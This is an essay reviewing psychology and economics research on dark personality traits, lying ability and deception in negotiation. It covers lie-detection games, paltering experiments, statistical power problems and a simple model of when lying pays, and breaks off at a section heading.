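Economists and psychologists have also tested people with dark traits in games where they make a choice without much discussion. In the prisoner's dilemma, the most familiar of these games, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. For example, they might get $3 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting pays better whatever the other player does,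 but both players earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

*The psychopath's dilemma* (Curry, Chesters and Viding, 2011) compared people's scores on a questionnaire, the Psychopathic Personality Inventory, with their behaviour in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and bargaining games. People who scored higher on certain subscales cooperated less, but the effects on bargaining were mixed. The subscale most closely tied to low cooperation was Machiavellian Egocentricity, so a result about "psychopathy" may concern selfishness that other researchers would call Machiavellian.

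Psychopathic traits don't make people defect at every opportunity. In a one-shot game described in Live Science's *Why It Pays to Be a Bit of a Psychopath*, students with higher psychopathy scores were more likely to betray a partner who interrupted them often, or one with whom they had less in common and so were less likely to meet again. The players did not know they would play only once, so it may have made sense to stay on good terms with someone they expected to see again. In a Durham University thesis, Hector found that psychopathic traits lowered students' offers in some money-splitting games but not in others.

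Gunnthorsdottir, McCabe and Smith (2002), in *Using the Machiavellianism instrument to predict trustworthiness in a bargaining game*, used a game in which the first player could take a modest, safe payment for both players or pass the decision to the second. Passing increased the money available, but the second player could then share it or keep nearly all of it. Mach-IV scores predicted whether second players shared the money, but not whether first players trusted them with the decision. More than half of second players with low or average scores shared the money, while high scorers overwhelmingly kept it.

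High Machs had an advantage here without face-to-face contact or room to improvise, which seems to conflict with Christie and Geis's theory. But keeping the money requires no persuasion, since the first player has already handed over control of it. The theory seems more plausible for explaining when high Machs can get other people to agree to something. Their values may be enough to explain what they do when they can just take the money.

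For the same reason, these games provide little evidence about skill. A second player who keeps the money comes out ahead in that round, but so would anyone else who made the same choice. PsyPost's *Brain wave monitoring reveals how psychopathic traits disrupt trust and reward* describes a study that recorded brain activity during decisions about trust. The researchers suggest that people with strong psychopathic traits understand the norm of cooperation but override it for an immediate advantage. Brain recordings can't establish what someone was thinking, but this interpretation fits the behaviour in these games. It also implies that people with ordinary scores could make the same selfish choices if they wanted to.

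### Small samples and many comparisons

Some of the positive results could easily be false alarms. A study that compares three dark traits with value claimed, value created and overall performance makes nine comparisons. If none of the traits had any effect, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be about 37% (1 − 0.95⁹), or somewhat less because the traits overlap. The problem is worse for questionnaires with many parts. The Psychopathic Personality Inventory has eight subscales, so comparing each with behaviour in just two games makes 16 comparisons. If those comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 56%.

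The way researchers analyse the data can matter just as much. *When do psychopathic traits affect cooperative behaviour?* found that, in a prisoner's dilemma played over many rounds, disinhibition, the impulsive side of psychopathy, did not affect the overall level of cooperation but made people less likely to keep cooperating from one round to the next. The paper also warns that a poor choice of statistical model can produce misleading results, and earlier experimenters faced similar choices.

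Small studies also exaggerate the effects they do detect. With 70 people, as in Park and colleagues' experiment, a correlation has to be at least about 0.24 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation between narcissism and economic gain were 0.15, a study of that size would detect it only about one time in four, and the published correlation would then be at least 50% larger than the true one. A replication of that size would probably fail even though the effect was real. This could explain why Park and colleagues found a gain and Kong didn't, but a true effect of zero could also explain it.

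The ticket experiment was larger, but the effect it tested for is harder to detect. Testing whether dark traits have a different effect in person and online means comparing two correlations, each from about half of the participants. With roughly 103 people in each half, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the correlations were at least about 0.40 apart, such as 0.20 in person and −0.20 online. Differences that large are unusual in personality research, so either the medium greatly changes the effect of dark traits, or the experiment was somewhat lucky to detect a difference.

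Ten Brinke and colleagues' findings on psychopathy are harder to attribute to chance. Both effects they found are what one would expect of a callous negotiator, who pushes for a larger share and takes less interest in what the other side needs. A chance result would be as likely to show psychopathic students claiming less. But the two effects may not be independent, because someone who spends the whole negotiation demanding concessions has less time to look for trades.

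Some of these studies also share researchers. Dana Carney worked on both the business-sale study and Park's study of narcissism, and Pamela Black worked on both the business-sale study and the ticket experiment. This overlap is normal in a small field and is not a sign of error, but a replication by an unconnected team would add more than another study from the same group.

### Students and professionals

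Most of these experiments used students with little or nothing at stake. The MBA students in Park and colleagues' study were closer to working negotiators, and those in Barry and Friedman's averaged three or four years of work experience, but probably few in either group had bargained for a living.

Experience could change the results in either direction. Professional counterparts have met bluster and false deadlines before, and may be harder to rattle or charm than undergraduates. If so, negotiators with psychopathic traits would gain less of an advantage in claiming value but still do as much damage to value creation, leaving them worse off than others overall. But callous people who do well in a negotiating job are more likely to stay in it, and they have had years to learn when cooperation helps them. Professionals who score high on psychopathy might create more value than students with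 the same scores.

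## Whether manipulative people lie better, and which abilities serve both skills

Bargaining results depend on greed and indifference to disapproval as well as skill at lying. To test whether people with dark traits are good at deceiving, researchers therefore tell every participant to lie and count how often listeners believe them. People high in Machiavellianism may tell lies in daily life that others would be ashamed to tell, but when everyone has to lie, any remaining advantage should come from ability.

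### Lying in groups of five

Wright, Berry and colleagues (2015), in *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive*, gave 75 adults the Mach-IV and questionnaires on narcissism, psychopathy, self-deception and how acceptable they found lying. The participants also said whether they were for or against things such as nuclear power and media censorship, so the researchers knew their real opinions. The participants then sat in circles of five. On each turn, one person received instructions on a tablet to speak about one of these topics for 20 to 30 seconds, either honestly or dishonestly, and the other four judged whether the speaker was telling the truth. Everyone spoke once honestly and once dishonestly on each of eight topics, and the best performers won £50 prizes.

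Each speaker therefore received 64 verdicts, half of them on lies and half on true statements. The researchers turned these into a detectability score:

detectability = *z*(share of lies judged false) − *z*(share of truths judged false)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 31% becomes about −0.49. A lower score means better lying. Here is how it would work for three speakers, with invented numbers:

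| Speaker | Lies judged false | Truths judged false | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 16 of 32 | 10 of 32 | 0.49 |
| Ben | 10 of 32 | 16 of 32 | −0.49 |
| Cleo | 6 of 32 | 6 of 32 | 0 |

The judges can partly tell Ana's lies from her honest statements. Ben lies so well that they doubt him more when he is honest. They trust Cleo most, but she scores zero because they doubt her lies and her truths equally often. The researchers used a separate credibility score to measure a general tendency to be believed, like Cleo's.

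The real participants had an average detectability of 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.50. Judges were right 51.5% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

Machiavellianism, psychopathy and narcissism were not significantly related to detectability or credibility. Their correlations with detectability were −0.10 (*p* = 0.38), −0.06 and 0.05. But people who found lying more acceptable were harder to detect when they lied, with a correlation of −0.25 (*p* = 0.034).

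The data are too weak to show that a relaxed attitude to lying makes people better at it and Machiavellianism doesn't. With 75 people, the 95% interval for the Machiavellianism correlation runs from about −0.32 to +0.13, so people high in Machiavellianism could be moderately better liars than others or slightly worse. The interval for acceptance of lying runs from about −0.45 to −0.02, and a standard test of the difference between the two correlations gives a *p* of about 0.27.

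The researchers also ran 20 tests, comparing five questionnaires with four measures of performance, and did not correct for the number of tests. The result for acceptance of lying was one of two that were significant; the other was that self-deceptive people were less credible. If there were no real effects and the tests were independent, two or more would be significant by chance about 26% of the time. A strict correction would require a *p* below 0.0025, and neither result comes close.

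Wright and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was modest, but argue that even the strongest relationship they found between a dark trait and deceptive ability would need 191 people to reach significance, and that it pointed towards worse lie detection, not better lying. However, this calculation assumes that the true correlations match those in their sample, which a modest sample cannot establish.

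Measurement error makes the problem worse. With 32 verdicts of each kind, chance alone would give a speaker's detectability score a standard error of about 0.31. Since the observed standard deviation was only 0.50, the score's reliability can't be much above 0.6. If the Mach-IV had a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of −0.30 would appear as about −0.19, and a study of 75 people would detect it only about 40% of the time.

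High Machs were slightly less detectable and slightly more credible, with a correlation of about 0.10 in each case. If detectability and credibility are independent, this implies a correlation of roughly 0.14 between Machiavellianism and getting a lie believed. That could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't show that the true correlation is zero.

A very large advantage looks unlikely. According to Christie and Geis's theory, the game should have suited high Machs, because players sat face to face, chose their own words and discussed subjects that many people have feelings about. If high Machs were as good at deceiving people as popular psychology claims, even a sample of 75 should have been enough to show it.

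### Older experiments and newer ones

The earlier record is just as mixed. According to Wright and colleagues, Exline and colleagues found in 1970 that high Machs lied more convincingly, but five further studies did not find this. DePaulo and Rosenthal (1979) had people lie on video and found that viewers caught high Machs less often. Manstead, Wagner and MacDonald (1986) failed to replicate this. Geis and Moon (1981) found that high Machs were better liars and seemed more credible, but were no better at spotting others' lies.

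A meta-analysis by Zuckerman, DePaulo and Rosenthal (1981) found no evidence that people high in Machiavellianism were better at deceiving. It is the best summary of the early work, but it appeared in the same year as Geis and Moon's study, which found an advantage, and five years before Manstead's, which did not.

A later experiment, reported in the doctoral thesis on the dark triad *Die dunkle Triade der Persönlichkeit* (Michels, 2021), gave liars much more time. Participants had about an hour to prepare three short stories about their own lives, two true and one invented. They told all three on camera, and 13 raters tried to pick out the invented one. Hearing three stories gave the raters a sense of how each person normally talked.

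The 50 participants in the final analysis fooled 61% of the raters on average. Random guessing would have been wrong 67% of the time, so the raters did only slightly better than chance. Neither the dark traits nor intelligence was meaningfully related to success at fooling raters. Michels had also expected intelligence to make manipulative people especially good liars, but found no sign of this.

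This null result is weaker evidence than the one from the group game. The reliability of the Machiavellianism questionnaire was only 0.52, and that of the lying score was 0.62. A true correlation of 0.30 would have appeared as about 0.17, so a study of 50 people would detect it only about one time in five. Michels himself urges great caution about the Machiavellianism results.

The group game has since had a partial replication, described in Dolan (2025), *Dark personality traits are associated with poorer lie detection among incarcerated individuals*. Turi and colleagues ran the game with 60 members of the public and 80 inmates of a Romanian maximum-security prison. Among members of the public, dark traits had no apparent link to lying or detecting lies. Prisoners with darker personalities were worse at detecting lies, and prisoners who had trouble describing their own feelings were less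 convincing liars.

The two studies by Wright and Michels and the public sample in the Romanian study include 185 people in total. Even if researchers could pool them perfectly, they would have an 80% chance of detecting an observed correlation only if it was at least about 0.21. So there may well be a modest advantage that the samples have been too small to detect.

All three studies asked people to say something untrue and sound sincere, but manipulators usually want the listener to do something. *The influence of the Dark Triad and communication medium on deceptive outcomes* (Crossley, 2016, a University of British Columbia thesis) came closer to testing this. It paired 204 psychology and business students to make a joint decision. One randomly chosen member of each pair tried to mislead the other to improve their own chances of winning a $500 raffle. Some pairs talked face to face and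 others online.

Psychopathy and narcissism were associated with less success online, but only among the people with the highest scores, who were mostly business students. Crossley reports no matching advantage for dark traits in person. Students who scored high on psychopathy or Machiavellianism also used more guarded language, which seems an odd way to try to win a partner's confidence.

The online penalty resembles the one in the ticket-selling experiment, which is encouraging, but both results come from the same research group, which includes Crossley. The online penalty also appeared only among the highest scorers. Because the 102 deceivers were divided between two media, the result probably depends on no more than a couple of dozen people.

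### Lying more often and feeling good at it

*What a tangled web we weave*, a study of 447 people by Jonason, Lyons and colleagues, found that people who scored higher on two dark traits, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, told more lies. Psychopathy was linked to lying for no reason, and Machiavellianism to white lies. Diary studies, in which people record their lies as they go along, also link Machiavellianism to telling more lies.

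People who score higher on these traits also tend to believe they are better liars. In *The Dark Triad and Deception Perceptions* (Wissing and Reinhard, 2019), 205 people rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I'm a good liar". Agreement correlated with Machiavellianism at 0.45, psychopathy at 0.44 and narcissism at 0.33. These correlations are much larger than any between a dark trait and tested lying ability in the experiments above.

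Part of the explanation may be that lies usually work. If listeners detect lies only slightly better than chance, nearly everyone who lies regularly will have plenty of successes. A high Mach could reasonably conclude from experience that lying is easy, without noticing that it is just as easy for everyone else.

A reputation for manipulation might therefore reflect how often someone lies rather than how well. If Ana tells four lies a week and Ben tells one, and listeners believe half the lies of each, Ana plants two false beliefs a week and Ben plants one every two weeks. Ana does more damage and will seem the more skilled manipulator, although her lies are no more convincing than Ben's.

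Wright and colleagues suggest that people who accept lying do it more often and get better with practice. They also considered whether such people give fewer signs of lying because they feel less guilt and anxiety, but acceptance of lying was unrelated to how guilty or anxious participants said they had felt. If practice helps much, it is puzzling that people high in Machiavellianism, who apparently get more of it, don't clearly lie better. Perhaps everyday lying is poor training, because listeners who see through a lie often say nothing, so the liar doesn't learn which lies failed.

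Staying calm also doesn't seem to be enough to lie convincingly. Wissing and Reinhard mention an experiment in which levels of the stress hormone cortisol fell in men high in Machiavellianism after they lied on camera. That fits the "cool syndrome" that Christie and Geis described, but a relaxed person can still tell an unconvincing story.

### Intelligence and quick lies

Lying takes more mental work than telling the truth. According to one common account, a liar first recalls the true answer and decides not to give it. While holding back the truth, the liar then has to invent a plausible alternative, mix it with accurate details, and remember it in case someone asks again. People who are better at these mental tasks ought to be better liars.

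In *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?*, Sarzyńska-Wawer, Hanusz and colleagues (2023) asked 400 adults in Poland for their views on divisive subjects, from compulsory vaccination to whether Robert Lewandowski is the best Polish footballer. Each participant then argued aloud, with no time to prepare, both for and against their real opinion on one topic, and did the same in writing on another. Three people judged the sincerity of each statement, so a lie could score from 0 to 3. The researchers measured fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, by having participants complete visual patterns. They also tested working memory, verbal fluency and the ability to switch between tasks.

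The analysis included about 320 people after exclusions. Those with higher fluid intelligence told more credible spoken lies, and the other abilities did not improve the prediction. The effect was small, explaining about 3% of the variation in credibility, which is equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.17. People who solved ten more of the 36 puzzles had about 1.6 times the odds of a higher credibility rating.

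For written lies, intelligence made no significant difference. Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues think this is because writers had time to plan and edit, which let slower thinkers catch up. That is plausible, and would also explain why intelligence didn't matter when Michels gave his storytellers an hour to prepare. But the evidence that intelligence affects spoken and written lies differently is weak. The estimated effect of each extra puzzle was 0.05 for spoken lies and 0.03 for written ones, each with a standard error of about 0.02. The difference is smaller than its standard error, so the effect could easily be the same in both.

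The judges read transcripts of the spoken lies, so they couldn't hear hesitation or see the speaker's face. The finding that intelligence improved the lies therefore applies only to their wording.

This ability may be a fairly general talent for argument. Statements that the judges believed were much longer than the ones they doubted (about 1,500 characters on average, compared with 960), and they were more abstract and had more complex sentences. Unlike the detectability score in the group game, the main analysis did not subtract how credible each person was when honest. A clever person might therefore have scored well just by arguing well for whichever side the instructions called for. Honest negotiators need the same talent to explain why a price is fair.

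Other evidence on ability is also modest. Michels notes that lying ability had no significant link to cognitive ability or emotional intelligence in an earlier version of the group game, while a 2019 doctoral thesis found that people with better working memory lied more successfully. Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 47 papers on children and adolescents in which lying correlated at 0.13 with the mental skills used to control attention and impulses.

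They also cite a 2005 study in which more intelligent people were better at faking personality test answers to match what an employer wanted. That suggests the Mach-IV may be especially likely to miss clever manipulators.

High Machs do not seem to be more intelligent than other people. Michels's *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* reports an average correlation with intelligence of 0.02 for Machiavellianism, 0.02 for narcissism and −0.08 for psychopathy. The Machiavellianism figure is based on 1,901 people in 15 samples, and its 95% interval runs only from about −0.02 to 0.07. The small negative correlation for psychopathy came mainly from its impulsive and antisocial side, while the side that involves charm and manipulation was unrelated to intelligence.

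Michels rejects the assumption that people who like to manipulate others are good at it. A complicated scheme might need a clever schemer, but people who like to scheme aren't necessarily clever.

### Emotional intelligence

Emotional intelligence seems closer to what a manipulator needs, because it includes knowing what another person feels and how to change it. *The relationship between emotional intelligence and the dark triad personality traits* (Miao, Humphrey and colleagues, 2018) pooled 38 studies and corrected the correlations for measurement error. People with higher emotional intelligence tended to score lower on Machiavellianism (correlation −0.29) and psychopathy (−0.17), while narcissism was unrelated to emotional intelligence (0.02).

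On average, high Machs appear to be somewhat worse than other people at reading and handling emotions. Many of the questionnaires ask people to rate their own emotional skills, but the correlation with Machiavellianism was about the same, at −0.31, for tests with right and wrong answers. So the low scores probably don't just reflect how high Machs describe themselves.

This may not be purely a lack of ability. Miao and colleagues point out that both kinds of measure treat empathy as a central part of emotional intelligence. Someone who understands that a friend is upset, but sees no reason to comfort them, may pick a "wrong" answer to a question about what to do next, and so lose marks because of their disposition rather than their ability. The results also depend heavily on the choice of questionnaire. The correlation with psychopathy was −0.43 with the 12-item Dirty Dozen scale, but 0.05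 with the much longer Psychopathic Personality Inventory.

Miao and colleagues found that emotionally intelligent people are less likely than others to score high on Machiavellianism. These correlations don't show whether emotional intelligence helps people who do want to manipulate. It could be less common among manipulative people and still make those who have it better at manipulating. Miao and colleagues therefore go further than the data allow when they conclude that their results do not support the idea that emotional intelligence has a dark side.

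To test that, researchers have to study people who have both high ability and bad intentions. The little evidence that exists is hard to reconcile. Michels cites a 2011 study by Côté and colleagues as evidence that high ability enables people with dark traits to act antisocially, and a 2013 study by Wall, Sellbom and Goodwin as evidence that it makes them less likely to do so openly. Both findings could be true if clever people with bad intentions choose methods that are harder to notice. Michels's own experiment found no combined effect of ability and dark traits on lying, but 50 people are far too few to test for one.

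The distinction matters because Miao and colleagues suggest that employers could use emotional intelligence scales to screen out applicants high in Machiavellianism. The correlation between the two is only about −0.3, so such a test would reject many harmless people. It would also tend to let through the minority of manipulators who read people well, presumably the ones an employer should worry about most.

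### Seeing the other side's point of view

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else knows, wants and believes, which is different from feeling sympathy for them. Ana needs it to realise that Ben would welcome the equipment, and she would also need it to pick a lie he would accept.

*The Dark Triad and the PID-5 Maladaptive Personality Traits* (Wissing and Reinhard, 2017) reports that earlier studies linked Machiavellianism and psychopathy to weaker theory of mind and less empathy. Those studies found the opposite for grandiose narcissism. If this is right, the people most inclined to manipulate tend to be slightly weaker in one of the main abilities they would need.

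It might help explain the null results in the lying experiments. High Machs may read their listeners less well but have had more practice at lying, and these two effects could roughly cancel out, leaving a correlation near zero. Nobody has shown this, and the two effects would have to be similar in size.

In their own experiment, Wissing and Reinhard showed 207 people videos of job candidates who were either truthful or lying about previous work. Accuracy in telling them apart was unrelated to Machiavellianism (−0.02), narcissism (−0.03) or psychopathy (−0.05). But people who scored high on psychopathy thought they had judged more of the videos correctly, so the overconfidence that goes with dark traits seems to extend a little to catching liars.

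### One skill or several

The group game offers some support for a general skill at deception. In Wright and colleagues' study, people whose lies were harder to detect also tended to be better at detecting lies. The correlation between how detectable people's lies were and how well they detected others' lies was −0.47, compared with −0.35 in an earlier run of the game. The Romanian study found a fairly weak link among members of the public and none among prisoners. Two older experiments without live interaction also found no significant link.

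Hesitation may partly explain the connection. Speakers in the group game took an average of 5.5 seconds to begin a lie and 4.1 seconds to begin a true statement, and those with a smaller difference between the two were harder to catch lying. Someone who knows that pauses give liars away can watch for them in others and avoid them when lying. A negotiator could use this knowledge honestly by noticing when a counterpart hesitates before making a "final offer".

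General credibility, the quality that Cleo has, seems an even better candidate for an ability that serves both skills. When a negotiator truthfully says that she can't pay more than $20, the seller usually has no way to check. If people tend to believe her, she can hold out for a good price without lying. The same manner would help her if she were lying and her real limit were $30, so she could start deceiving people without learning anything new. People differ a lot in how credible they seem. A meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo, cited by Wright and colleagues, suggested that they vary more in this than in how detectable their lies are or how well they detect other people's.

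Other parts of lying well, such as suppressing the truth and keeping a false story consistent, have little use in honest negotiation. A good negotiator also has to come up with terms and keep track of several issues at once, and a successful liar may be very bad at both. So the two skills probably share some abilities but not all.

An ability can help with both negotiating and lying and still leave the two skills almost unrelated across people. If an ability correlates with negotiation at *a* and with lying at *b*, and the two skills have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at *a* × *b*. Barry and Friedman found a correlation of 0.40 between cognitive ability and joint value in the shopping-mall negotiation, and the Polish study implies one of about 0.17 between fluid intelligence and credible spoken lies. Multiplying these gives about 0.07, though this is a rough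 estimate because the figures come from very different tests.

Several shared abilities could together produce a higher correlation between negotiating and lying than intelligence alone would. If emotion reading and general credibility each contributed as much as intelligence, and the three were independent, the correlation would be about 0.2. Other influences could lower it, such as a strong conscience that leads someone to practise honest bargaining and avoid practising lies. On their own, intelligence's correlations with the two skills are compatible with almost any correlation between the skills, from about −0.83 to 0.97, so this kind of indirect evidence can make a link plausible but can't measure it.

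A direct test would have the same people negotiate and play the lying game. Each participant would first negotiate with four partners, which would give a score with a reliability of about 0.80. They would then play the lying game with a group of strangers, for a reliability of about 0.6. With those reliabilities, a true correlation of 0.30 between the two skills would produce an observed correlation of about 0.21, and a study of 185 people would have an 80% chance of detecting it.

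The scoring would matter as much as the sample size. Researchers should score the negotiation by joint value, so that the score doesn't also reward lying, and should measure everyone's intelligence and ability to read emotions. They should measure both how often listeners believe each person's lies and how well listeners tell those lies from truths. The second measure alone would give Cleo an average score, even though she may be the most effective deceiver in the group.

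Even this would cover only part of manipulation. In the group game, speakers talked for half a minute at most, and listeners who believed a lie risked only missing out on a £50 prize. A skilled manipulator may spend months finding out that a colleague is lonely or afraid of losing their job, then exploit this without saying anything false. Someone who does that well could still lie unconvincingly in the group game.

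## When lying pays in single and repeated negotiations

A negotiator can profit from lying without being an especially good liar, since most listeners catch lies only slightly more often than they would by guessing. Whether a lie is profitable depends more on how much the liar gains if the other side believes it and how much the liar loses if the other side later finds out. In a one-off deal between strangers, a liar who is found out may lose nothing.

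### Conceding what you already wanted

Suppose Ana and Ben also have to decide when to close their business, and both want to do it in June. If Ana realises this first, she can claim to prefer December, let Ben talk her into June, and ask for a quarter of the equipment in return, even though she has given up nothing. Not counting points for the date, they end up with the third deal in the earlier table, in which Ana gets 85 points and Ben gets 60.

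O'Connor and Carnevale (1997), in *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy*, studied this tactic in simulated negotiations and found that participants used it in 28% of them. Some stated a false preference, as Ana did. Others kept quiet when the other side offered them what they wanted on the shared issue. The tactic was more common among people who cared mainly about their own results, and less common when both sides had realised they wanted the same thing.

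Negotiators who lied to hide a shared interest got favourable outcomes. But they chose for themselves whether to lie, so it's hard to tell how much the lie contributed. Ambitious people may lie more and also push harder on everything else. Negotiators' aspirations predicted good outcomes better than how accurately they understood the other side, so reading people well may not matter much here. Ana does need to notice the shared interest before she can hide it, but Ben may have told her about it himself, since telling the other side what you want is usually good practice.

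### Misleading with true statements

A negotiator can also deceive someone using only true statements. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) calls this "paltering". For example, when asked about past problems, the seller of a car that has twice failed to start might say that it started perfectly last week in freezing weather.

To measure what paltering gains, researchers had 80 students each play the owner of a piece of land worth $36–44 million for ordinary housing but more than $60 million for commercial development. Each student met a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers and planned to build commercially. When the student asked about those plans, the buyer told the truth, lied, or paltered by saying that the firm had only ever developed residential property.

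Students then wrote down the lowest price they would accept. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how willing they would be to negotiate with this buyer again, once before learning the buyer's real plan and once after.

| Buyer's answer | Lowest price accepted | Sellers who guessed the real plan | Willing to deal again | Change after learning the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | $53.6m | 92% | 5.78 | −0.26 |
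| Palter | $46.5m | 8% | 5.48 | −2.11 |
| Lie | $45.2m | 3% | 5.38 | −2.12 |

The buyer's figure was always $60 million, and the sale price was the average of that and the seller's figure. Compared with telling the truth, paltering saved the buyer about $3.6 million and lying saved about $4.2 million. The difference between paltering and lying was not statistically significant. Sellers trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally until they learned the plan.

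Because the researchers decided which buyers would deceive, this study is better evidence than O'Connor and Carnevale's that deception itself brings in money. The buyers also followed a script, so the gain didn't depend on a natural talent for lying. But the honest buyers had to volunteer the fact that would cost them the most money. A real buyer could decline to discuss the plans without deceiving anyone, and might still keep some of the savings.

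Rogers and colleagues also warn that paltering makes deadlock more likely. This experiment gives no sign of that, since the three sellers who demanded more than the buyer's $60 million had all heard the truth. But *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining* (Boles, Croson and Murnighan, 2000) cites two earlier studies that support the warning, in which inexperienced negotiators who tried to deceive mostly produced more disagreements rather than better deals.

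Many people seem to prefer paltering to lying even when it pays less. In an online experiment by Rogers and colleagues, 550 people imagined selling a used car for a $1 bonus. Honesty gave them a 30% chance of a sale. Half could tell a lie that raised the chance to 80%, and 55% of them did. The other half could palter, which raised it only to 60%, and 71% did. The second group rated the palter as much more ethical than the first group rated the lie. But sellers in the land experiment, once they knew the truth, rated palterers and liars as similarly dishonest.

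In the paper's survey of 184 executives on a negotiation course, 52% said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations, and 21% said they told outright lies. This result needs more caution than the experiments. The research blog Data Colada has published what it describes as evidence of fraud in four other papers by Francesca Gino, one of this paper's authors. Gino has denied committing fraud. According to Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of her co-authors say she helped collect data for the survey but not for the other studies, and the fourth doesn't know. Many Co-Authors posts co-authors' accounts of where data came from without checking them. Gino declined to take part, arguing in Francesca v Harvard's *Reactions to the Many Co-Authors Project* that the project let others blame her for their own flawed studies.

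### Who uses these tactics

People with dark traits say they are more willing to use unethical tactics. *People with dark personalities more likely to use unethical tactics in negotiations* (Dolan, 2025) describes two studies in India by Sujit Sekhar and Nishant Uppal. In the first, 283 managers answered questions about their "dark core", a general tendency to harm others for one's own ends and justify it afterwards. They also reported how often they used five kinds of tactic, including false promises and misrepresenting facts. Managers with higher dark-core scores reported using all five more often.

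Some of this link is nearly true by definition, because the dark core includes manipulativeness. A manager who admits to manipulating people in general will probably admit to doing it in negotiations. The second study is more informative because it varied the situation. In it, 221 business students imagined being a supervisor negotiating with a subordinate and rated how likely they would be to use unethical tactics. They said they were more willing when the tactics would earn them more, and less willing when the two people depended on each other for future success. Students with high dark-core scores paid less attention to this dependence, especially when the potential gain was large.

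The evidence above is all about what people say they would do. *Ethical and unethical negotiation tactic usage*, a Purdue University dissertation, found in two studies that people who scored higher on the dark triad were more likely to choose unethical tactics. A third study, in which participants negotiated face to face, gave this only limited support. People with dark traits may overstate how ruthless they are, or others may lie more than they expect to once they are bargaining.

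Friendliness can also lead to lying. *The Dark Side of Rapport* (2011) reports three experiments in which the two sides' essential needs conflicted, so they could reach a deal only if at least one side behaved unethically. For example, a seller's instructions might rule out the only use the buyer has in mind. Negotiators with high rapport behaved unethically more often than those with low rapport, whether the rapport came from meeting in person instead of online or from a short exercise beforehand.

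One possible explanation is that people who like each other want to reach an agreement, and in this case only misconduct would produce one. So negotiators may be less willing to tell a lie that takes money from someone they like, but still willing to tell one that saves the deal. Simply reminding negotiators that their actions can have long-term effects on their reputation reduced the misconduct without reducing satisfaction, trust or willingness to work together again. At least some of the lying therefore seems to have come from not thinking about the future.

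### A model of repeated lying

A simple hypothetical model can illustrate how much the future ought to matter. Ana and Ben negotiate round after round. Ana earns *s* points per round by dealing honestly, and a lie adds *g* points. Ben discovers the lie with probability *p* and, if so, never deals with her again. Ana values a point in the next round at *δ* times a point now, where *δ* is less than 1 because she is impatient or because the relationship might end for some other reason.

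If Ana is always honest, her earnings are worth

*s* + *δs* + *δ*²*s* + … = *s*/(1 − *δ*)

If she lies in every round, she earns *s* + *g* each time, but the relationship survives Ben's scrutiny only with probability 1 − *p*. Her earnings are then worth

(*s* + *g*)/(1 − *δ*(1 − *p*))

Lying pays when the second amount is larger than the first, which simplifies to

*g* > *sδp*/(1 − *δ*)

The right-hand side is the value of all future honest dealing with Ben, multiplied by the chance of losing it. With *s* = 10 and *δ* = 0.9, that future dealing is worth 90 points. If Ben discovers one lie in ten, a lie has to add more than 9 points to be worthwhile, which would nearly double Ana's earnings for the round. If he discovers one in fifty, it has to add only more than 1.8 points.

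The chance of meeting again matters just as much. If *δ* falls to 0.5, the threshold at *p* = 0.1 drops from 9 to 1. In a last round, *δ* is effectively zero, so any gain is enough to make lying pay.

The threshold is the same for a single lie as for a habit of lying, because Ana faces the same choice in every round she reaches. In reality, Ben might grow more suspicious with each lie, in which case an occasional lie could benefit Ana even though constant lying wouldn't.

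Ana stands to lose only the amount by which Ben is better than her next-best option. Suppose they make a deal like the earlier one every year, and she gets 80 points if she is honest and 85 if she lies. If she could easily find another partner and earn 50, then *s* is 30 and her future with Ben is worth 270 points more than one without him. Risking that for 5 points makes sense only if the chance of discovery is below about 1.9%. If she had no alternative to Ben, the chance would have to be below 0.7%.

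The model's strongest assumption is that discovering a lie ends the relationship. Real negotiators may instead complain, demand better terms or forgive, and in several experiments researchers have studied how they respond.

### How people punish a liar

Boles and colleagues paired 220 business students anonymously by computer to play four rounds of an ultimatum game. In each round, a proposer offered a responder part of a pot of money. If the responder refused, the proposer got nothing and the responder got a fixed sum of between $1 and $5. The pots were $27, $47, $25 and $13. Some responders knew the size of the pot, while others knew only that it was between $10 and $50. Both players could send messages, so a proposer could pretend that a large pot was small.

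Proposers and responders were each deceptive in about 14% of rounds. Responders could exaggerate the sum they would get by refusing. Four-fifths of the proposers' deceptions were outright lies. Proposers offered uninformed responders less than informed ones only in the $47 round, about 38% of the pot instead of 45%, or roughly $3 less.

The players thought the game would end after two rounds. The researchers then told some responders how large the first two pots had been, and announced two more rounds with the same partner. In the third round, responders accepted only 36% of offers from exposed deceivers, compared with 79% from deceivers who had not been exposed, even though the exposed deceivers offered more on average (50% of the pot, compared with 45%).

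Responders who learned of the deception earned an average of $6.45 in that round, compared with $11.05 for those who had been deceived but didn't know it. People were therefore willing to give up money to punish a liar, even when the liar was now making a fair offer.

These percentages come from very few people. Only 11 deceivers were exposed, and 4 of them had their offers accepted, compared with 11 of the 14 who were not exposed. An exact test on those counts gives a *p*-value of about 0.05. The researchers' own test of whether exposure hurt deceivers more than honest proposers gave a *p*-value of 0.07. The result is plausible, but the size of the penalty is uncertain.

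A rough calculation suggests that the penalty for exposure was large compared with the gain from lying. An exposed deceiver could expect to keep about $4.50 of the third pot (half of $25, about 36% of the time), while an unexposed one could expect about $10.80. If a lie let a proposer offer $3 less in the second round, it would have paid off over these two rounds only if the chance of exposure was below about half. But the $3 is the gain from dealing with an uninformed responder, so the gain from the lie itself could be smaller.

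Exposed deceivers didn't raise their offers significantly more than unexposed ones did, and very few apologised. Responders said they were less interested in dealing again with people who had deceived them. They could refuse an offer but couldn't look for another partner, because the computer kept each pair together. The experiment therefore supports the assumption that people punish lies they discover, but not that they always end the relationship.

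### Trust after a broken promise

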